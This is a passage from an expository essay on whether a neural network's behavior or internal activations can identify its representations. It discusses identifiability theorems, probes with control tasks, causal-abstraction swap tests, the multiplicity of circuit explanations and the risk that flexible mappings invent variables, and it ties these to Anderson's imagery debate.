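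For example, suppose a network has one input x and one hidden unit, with input weight 2, bias −2 and output weight 3. Its output is zero until x reaches 1 and then rises by 6 per unit of x. The position of the kink shows that the bias and the input weight have equal size and opposite signs. The change in slope shows that the input and output weights multiply to 6. An observer can't distinguish these weights from an input weight of 4, a bias of −4 and an output weight of 1.5, but the two sets differ only by the harmless rescaling.

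With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches on along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. A unit in a later layer switches on along a line that bends wherever it crosses the line of an earlier unit. The straight lines therefore identify the first layer, the bends show which units come later, and the size of a bend reveals the weight between the two units. Rolnick and Körding proved that an experimenter can recover the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to reordering and rescaling. The proof has several conditions:

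- The network is fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, and all its hidden units are rectified.
- Every switch of a unit changes the slope of the output, so that no switch is hidden.
- The switching lines of any two connected units cross somewhere.
- The network isn't one of a set of exceptions so rare that random weights would have no chance of producing one.
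- The experimenter can choose the inputs and see the outputs without noise.

The small networks with products of 1 and 2 and of 1.5 and 1.5 are exceptions, because their units switch at exactly the same point. The third condition fails more often. If a later unit is always off when a certain earlier unit is on, the weight between them never affects the output, so we can't determine it from the outputs.

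In tests on networks with two to four layers, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer, and in the two-layer networks they also recovered most of the second. Most layers in these small networks had ten units. *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) lists scaling and complex architectures as limitations of the method.

Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved a related theorem, restated in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, about ReLU networks in which no layer is wider than the one before. Except in special cases, if the architecture of such a network is known, its outputs over some limited region of inputs determine its weights, up to reordering and rescaling.

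The two skulls don't contradict these theorems, because the theorems require an exact match over whole regions and Kumar and colleagues had only a close match at separate points. The skull networks also used sine waves and other functions that the theorems don't cover. Exactness matters even in the one-unit example, where the unit that switches on at 1 could be replaced with two units that switch on at 0.99 and 1.01, each adding 3 to the slope. The output would change only between those two points, by at most 0.03. An experimenter who can measure outputs only to the nearest tenth couldn't tell whether the network has one hidden unit or two.

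### What the probabilities reveal about the last hidden layer

In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved a result that assumes much less about the network but recovers less of it. The result applies to many image classifiers and language models. In these networks, the last hidden layer has M activations, written f(x) for an input x. Each possible output y, such as a word, has its own list of M weights, g(y). The network multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products to get the output's score, f(x)·g(y). The output's probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

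The layers before the last one can be of any kind, but the theorem also requires the two networks to give exactly the same probabilities for all inputs and outputs. The outputs must be diverse enough that, in each network, the differences between the weight lists of pairs of outputs point in M independent directions, which takes at least M + 1 outputs. If both conditions hold, the last hidden layers of the two networks are related by an invertible matrix A, with f′(x) = Af(x).

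The proof compares two outputs at a time. Dividing one output's probability by the other's cancels the denominator they share, and taking the logarithm leaves f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)). This quantity must be the same in both networks, so M suitable pairs of outputs give M equations for the M unknown activations.

In a made-up example, M is 2 and the possible outputs are "cat", "dog" and "bird". For one picture, both networks give log odds of 1 for "cat" over "bird" and 2 for "dog" over "bird". In the first network, the weight differences for these pairs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the activations must be 1 and 2. In the second, the differences are (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the activations u and v must satisfy u + v = 1 and v = 2, which makes them −1 and 2. For every picture, activations (p, q) in the first network correspond to (p − q, q) in the second. If "cat" and "dog" were the only outputs, there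 would be one equation for two unknowns, and the activations could vary freely in one direction.

A linear relation is more restricted than Anderson's f, which could be any code that a program can reverse. It preserves straight lines and midpoints, and any quantity that the next layer of one network could compute as a weighted sum can also be computed as a weighted sum in the other. It does not preserve distances or show what each unit represents. The admission networks that count adults and people are also linearly related, so behavior could not show which of the two quantities a unit represents.

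The theorem does not cover earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last hidden layers were more closely related to each other than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, though the four models don't give exactly equal probabilities. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) contains a similar result, that the final-layer activations of behaviorally equivalent models are related by an invertible matrix and a constant shift.

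### Nearly equal probabilities

Two separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so it matters whether the result still holds when the probabilities differ slightly. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that it can fail for the same family of networks. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the networks have at least M + 1 outputs, the divergence between two of them can be arbitrarily small even though no matrix relates their last hidden layers.

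The difference can be in the probabilities of unlikely outputs. Suppose two networks both give "cat" a probability of 0.9999 for some picture. One gives "dog" 0.00009 and "truck" 0.00001, and the other reverses these two numbers. The divergence between their outputs is only about 0.0002. But the odds of "dog" over "truck" are 9 to 1 in one network and 1 to 9 in the other, so the logarithms of the odds are 2.2 and −2.2. The proof by Roeder and colleagues depends on logarithms like these.

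Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of networks in which the outputs' weight vectors pointed in different directions, and they shuffled those directions in the second network. They then made all the vectors longer, which pushes the probability of the favored output toward 1. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The representations stayed as dissimilar as before, with a correlation of about 0.001, where 1 means that a matrix relates them perfectly.

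They saw something similar in networks trained to classify small photographs. In one network, the activations for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another they lay between those for automobiles and horses. The two networks performed almost equally well, and the correlation between their representations was 0.55. The divergence between their output probabilities was about 1.1, so the pair shows that networks can perform almost equally well with different representations, but it doesn't show this for networks with nearly equal output probabilities.

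Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities and gives unlikely outputs as much weight as likely ones. If two networks are within ε of each other by this measure, then after allowing for certain linear changes, the dissimilarity of their last hidden layers is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of activations in the layer. The proof needs a stronger form of the diversity condition, for sets containing all but one of the labels, and further technical assumptions. The limit is useful only when 2Mε is less than 1, which requires ε below 0.25 for two activations and below 0.0005 for a thousand. The photograph classifiers were about 1.55 apart, much too far for the limit to be useful. In experiments with simple made-up data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations.

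### The class of rivals

The table compares the results by the rivals they allow.

| Result | Rivals allowed | What must match | What the match then fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson's copies | Any computable model that keeps the same distinctions | Responses and their times | The pattern of states, but not the format |
| Rectified networks | Fully connected rectified networks that meet the conditions | Outputs, exactly | All hidden weights, up to reordering and rescaling |
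| Last hidden layer, exact match | Networks that turn scores into probabilities in the same way | Probabilities, exactly | The last hidden layer, up to an invertible matrix |
| Last hidden layer, near match | The same networks, with more diverse outputs | Logarithms of probabilities, closely | The last hidden layer, approximately, up to certain linear changes |

The theorems are consistent with Anderson's argument, because he granted that behavior might identify a representation if someone could justify restricting the theories under consideration. Researchers can justify this for the networks because engineers built them and know what kind of units they contain. To justify a similar restriction for the mind, researchers would need to know what Pylyshyn called its functional architecture, and they don't yet know it.

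Without a restriction on the kinds of system considered, behavior on a finite set of inputs cannot identify a network's representations. A stored list of answers, or a network with units of another kind, can match a rectified network on those inputs. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes such a case for theories of human thought. It argues that neural networks with humanlike behavior undermine much of the behavioral evidence psychologists had cited to show that people think by manipulating symbols.

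*Representation in large language models* (2025) extends the doubt from the format of representations to whether a system has them at all. In its example, Maha has to drive her children home from school. If she succeeds, she may have used a mental map, or only a rule that happens to work in her town, such as taking every right turn. If she fails, she may still have a map, because it could be inaccurate or construction could have closed the roads. The paper concludes that no behavior can show whether Maha, or a language model, has representations.

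Even recovering all of a network's weights would leave part of the imagery dispute open. If the network's first layer has nine units, one for each cell of a 3×3 grid, theorists could still describe the units' activations as either an array or nine statements about cells. To choose between these descriptions, they would have to check whether later layers treat neighboring cells differently from distant ones, and agree on whether that is enough to make the first layer a picture.

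## Whether access to a network's internal states settles the format

Anderson allowed that decisive evidence from inside the brain could settle the format, but nobody had any in 1978. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what the sciences of the mind would be like if researchers had unlimited power to record and alter brain activity. Researchers who study artificial networks already have nearly that much access to them. They can record every activation exactly, change any of them and run the same input again, limited mainly by computing time.

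Activations are only numbers, so a researcher needs a mapping from the numbers to what they stand for before saying that some of them hold a picture, a description or a count. Unlike the grid that Anderson imagined on the brain's surface, a layer of several thousand activations rarely forms a recognizable picture. Researchers therefore have to construct the mapping, which may itself perform computation that they then attribute to the network.

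### Probes and random labels

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, a probe might use the activations for each word in a sentence to predict whether the word is a noun or a verb. Neuroscientists decode brain scans in a similar way, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one point in such a scan typically averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

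A probe still tests a format together with a process, because the researcher supplies the process that reads the activations. Suppose two activations each hold a 0 or a 1. A probe with a hidden layer can learn to report perfectly whether the two digits are equal, even if the network never compares them. A linear probe, which only checks a weighted sum against a threshold, gets at most three of the four possible combinations right.

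Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict 45 grammatical tags from the first layer of ELMo, a language model. They then assigned each word a random tag, the same one in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorize them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

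| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict the real tags about equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units predicts the random tags almost as well. Its success on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organizes words by grammar. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

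Selectivity doesn't completely separate the probe from the representation. To learn the random tags, a probe has to identify each word from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks for this reason. Its probing method reached 74 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which also accounts for the effort of learning them.

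Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

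Even a probe that passes such controls may find information that the network doesn't use. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a linear probe that could tell true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model is determining truth by its early to middle layers. The accuracy doesn't establish this, because a layer can contain information that no later layer uses. The wording of the statements might also contribute to the probe's accuracy. For probes that detect harmful requests, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends comparing the probe with a classifier given only the text, on prompts whose words don't reveal the label.

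### Swapping part of one run into another

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information. One common method is to remove the direction in activation space that a probe relies on and check whether the network still does its task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing one direction doesn't test whether the network depends on the information. If a layer stores the same fact along two directions, the network can still use the second after the researcher removes the first, and a newly trained probe would find the fact there.

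Researchers can also test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be mapped to parts of the network's state so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to unify many methods for studying networks. The usual test runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, then repeats the base run with one part of the internal state copied from the source run. The algorithm predicts the resulting output.

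Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether they show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm decides whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, stores the results in two inner variables, and answers yes if they agree.

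In their small network, each object is a 0 or a 1. For objects a, b, c and d, four rectified units compute a − b, b − a, c − d and d − c. The first two are both zero only if a and b match, and the last two only if c and d match. In a slightly simplified version of the later layers, the network adds each pair of units and answers yes if the totals are equal.

| Run | Four units | Answer |
|---|---|---|
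| Base: 0, 0 and 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | No |
| Source: 1, 0 and 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | No |
| Base, with units 1 and 2 from the source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Base, with units 1 and 3 from the source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | No |

In the base run the first pair matches, and in the source run it doesn't. If the algorithm takes its first variable from the source, it has two mismatched pairs and should answer yes. Copying units 1 and 2 produces this answer, but copying units 1 and 3 doesn't. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis that units 1 and 3 hold the first variable. Researchers repeat these swaps on many inputs and report the proportion of correct predictions as the interchange intervention accuracy.

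The swap also meets many philosophers' requirement that a representational state be able to misrepresent. The changed units 1 and 2 indicate a mismatch although a and b are both 0, and the answer is wrong in the way this error predicts. But pictures can be wrong too, as Anderson's chessboard with the misplaced king was, so this requirement doesn't distinguish pictures from propositions.

A network that learns a task by itself is rarely organized so neatly. When Geiger and other colleagues trained one on this task, they couldn't find groups of units that matched the algorithm's variables. They found matches after rotating the layer's activation space, which replaces each activation with a weighted sum of the activations. To find the rotation, they used distributed alignment search, which trains the mapping so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm would give.

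### Tens of thousands of explanations for one function

More than one mapping may pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for explanations of networks small enough to allow it. They trained one network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first listed the network's circuits, the subsets of its units and connections that lead from input to output, and found that 85 of them computed the function perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. Different combinations of gates can compute the same function. For example, "exclusive or" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or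 about 45,500 in all.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings that passed every swap test, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

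These counts probably overstate the number of real rivals. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit, and a network that computes something twice has two circuits that are both correct. Also, a circuit that works when researchers delete everything else may not be the one the intact network uses. The result about the two algorithms is more serious, because both algorithms passed the swap test, which is meant to show which intermediate steps a network takes.

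Work on larger models has found similar problems. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report that small changes in the data or search settings lead to very different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that circuits from equally defensible analyses are not interchangeable in what they do. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. The amount of indeterminacy therefore varies from case to case, and researchers can measure it.

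Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that works, which is close to Anderson's advice to build one adequate model. But an explanation that works isn't enough for someone who wants to know which format the network uses, because two working explanations may differ on the format.

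### Mappings that do the network's work

The more freedom a mapping has, the less we learn about the network from a successful test. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the two-pair task. It stores two values: whether the first pair matches, and the final answer, which it computes directly from all four objects. It never stores whether the second pair matches. But the two stored values determine this, so a mapping can translate them into the algorithm's two variables.

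Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. A researcher can then carry out the swap in four steps:

1. The circuit holds (match, no).
2. The mapping translates this into (match, mismatch), since "no" means that the pairs differ.
3. The researcher replaces the first variable with "mismatch".
4. The inverse mapping translates (mismatch, mismatch) back into (mismatch, yes).

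The circuit now outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts, but only because the mapping changed "no" to "yes" and the circuit passed that answer on. If the researcher had changed the stored value directly, the circuit would have held (mismatch, no) and still output no.

Anderson's copies rely on the same kind of translation. They would also pass a swap test on whole states, because replacing x with x′ in the original corresponds to replacing f(x) with f(x′) in the copy. Interventions therefore leave the format undetermined if the mapping can be any reversible code.

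Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. If the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite strings of text do.
- Every input produces its own distinct state in each layer.
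- In each layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the mapping recover the whole input from any state, and the third lets it use a state that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts after a swap. The network then needs only a separate state for each input and a way to reach each output. The theorem shows that such a mapping exists but not that anyone can find it.

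Sutter and colleagues showed in experiments that such mappings are often easy to find, even for networks that can't do the task. In their language task, a sentence mentions two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other. The algorithm has one inner variable that records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, the swaps gave the predicted answer 100 percent of the time in untrained language models with random weights. On the task with two pairs, a random network reached over 80 percent.

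Sutter and colleagues' mappings failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. The mappings had apparently learned about particular names rather than a variable that the network uses for any name. But they did generalize to new examples in the main tests, so a researcher who hadn't thought to change the names would have missed the failure.

### Limiting the mapping to linear functions

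A linear mapping can't translate the states of the circuit that stores the answer into the algorithm's variables. With 1 for "match" and "yes" and 0 for "mismatch" and "no", the states (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same midpoint as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Linear functions preserve midpoints, so the translated pairs would also need to share a midpoint. But (1, 1) and (0, 0) translate to (1, 1) and (0, 1), with midpoint (0.5, 1), while (1, 0) and (0, 1) translate to (1, 0) and (0, 0), with midpoint (0.5, 0). If only linear mappings are allowed, the test therefore rejects the claim that the circuit's two values contain the algorithm's variables.

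The limit also mattered in the language models. As one of them learned the task, swaps under a linear mapping became more accurate as the model's own performance improved, while swaps under a flexible mapping were nearly perfect from the start. A test with the flexible mapping can't show what the network learned, because its result is nearly the same before and after learning.

Researchers have some independent reasons for the limit. Each unit works on a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can use linearly available information in one step. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) tries to derive the success of linear methods from architectural constraints. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stored a causal variable nonlinearly.

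But that record partly reflects researchers' methods, since a search limited to linear mappings can't find a variable that needs a nonlinear one. Small recurrent networks have learned to store a sequence of symbols in a nonlinear code, in which the size of an activation pattern indicates a symbol's position. Sutter and colleagues think the choice of mapping should depend on what researchers know about the particular case, and they see no principled way to trade a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

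Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes mappings that combine two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs but plays no part in the task and one that changes the output. Its main example is two-digit addition, where an algorithm might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. If a model uses such a variable to solve 27 + 64, copying in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81.

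A made-up network shows how a mapping can produce this result when no carry variable exists. Suppose the network adds correctly by some other method. One direction, c, is 1 for problems that need a carry and −1 for the rest, but no later layer uses it. A second direction, s, is normally 0. Raising it to 1 or more adds 10 to the answer, and lowering it to −1 or less subtracts 10. A researcher chooses the linear mapping u = c and w = s − c, and treats u as the carry variable. After a swap, s equals w from the base plus u from the source.

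| Base problem | Source problem | w from the base | u from the source | s after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 (carry) | 18 + 11 (no carry) | −1 | −1 | −2 | 81 |
| 18 + 11 (no carry) | 27 + 64 (carry) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 39 |
| 27 + 64 (carry) | 38 + 45 (carry) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 91 |

The network's answers all match the carry algorithm's predictions, although the network never carries. The mapping adds a connection from c to s that the network doesn't have.

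Rotations alone had not revealed a carry variable in the language model Llama3.1-8b. Sutter, Yao and colleagues added a linear adjustment of two dimensions and found one that passed many swap tests. When they deleted those two dimensions, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1 percent on average. This is good evidence that the model hardly needs the supposed variable, but it isn't proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

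They also moved states in the two dimensions and recorded when the output changed. Ordinary addition problems all lay in a region where nothing changed, and only artificial states reached the regions where the output rose or fell by 10. They applied the same kind of mapping to subject-verb agreement, which models actually perform, and found that singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions where the output was a matching singular or plural verb. A variable that a network uses should vary in ordinary runs as it does in the experiment.

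### Variables that an analysis overlooks

Researchers can test a mapping only for variables they have thought of or found, and common ways of finding them favor some variables over others. *Representation biases* describes how Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report two features of its input. The network could compute the easy feature as a weighted sum, while the hard one was highly nonlinear. It learned both perfectly, but in the last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variation in activations and the hard one for only about 5 percent.

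How much an activation varies is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. Suppose one activation is either 3 or −3 and another is either 1 or −1. The first has nine times the variance, but if their output weights are 1 and 3 respectively, each changes its output score by the same amount. A researcher who looks only at the directions with the most variation would find the first and might miss the second.

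Comparisons between networks have the same bias. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard features sometimes looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy ones. This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not linearly related to each other.

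Interventions don't completely correct this bias, because researchers usually intervene on directions that an earlier analysis picked out. They can therefore confirm that those directions matter without discovering the others. A strong intervention on one mechanism can also overwhelm a second that contributes to the same output, making the first look like the only one.

*Representation biases* gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. This technique lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate state contains the information, but someone who recorded them all would find no simple trace of the quantities involved. Such calculations are too slow for many purposes, which is a reason to expect ordinary networks to use simpler codes. But this is an argument from efficiency, much like the one Anderson made about the mind, and the recorded states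 alone don't establish that the codes are simpler.

### Evidence that could justify a mapping

Researchers with access to a network's internal states can establish some facts that psychologists had to assume. One is whether a format distinguishes the states it needs to, which Hayes-Roth accused Anderson of taking for granted. For example, a researcher can give a network the two diagonals of a 2×2 grid and check whether a layer's activations differ. The researcher can also find exactly which later activations depend on a given unit, and whether the network's answers change when that unit is removed. None of these tests requires deciding what the unit represents.

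Claims about the algorithm or the variables do require one, and so do claims about mistakes. If a network fails on a single input, we can say that it runs a simple algorithm imperfectly, or that it perfectly runs an algorithm that includes an exception for that input. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that the first description may explain more, but the second fits the network exactly.

Several kinds of evidence would make a mapping more credible. Researchers can fix the kind of mapping before the experiment and try it on a network with random weights, where it should fail. They can test it on new names, numbers or tasks. They can also check whether the variable takes the same values in ordinary runs, whether deleting it harms the network's performance, and whether later weights use it directly. A mapping that passed all these tests would be hard to dismiss as the researcher's own invention.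 The limit on mappings would then rest on the network's known basic operations, the kind of support Pylyshyn wanted from the mind's functional architecture.

Researchers could settle a dispute like the one about rotated letters by changing parts of the stored letter and observing the later layers. If the network stores directions, changing the few quantities that a linear mapping finds should affect those layers in the same way as turning the letter. If it stores a grid, changing one quantity should have the same effect as filling or emptying a single cell.

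Even this evidence would leave open whether nine units form a grid or a list of statements about a grid's cells. In networks built for images, later weights treat every pair of neighboring cells the same way, wherever the pair lies in the grid. The network's structure therefore determines which cells are neighbors, as Palmer's criterion for an intrinsic representation requires. But someone who defines a picture differently could accept this and still call the nine activations a list.
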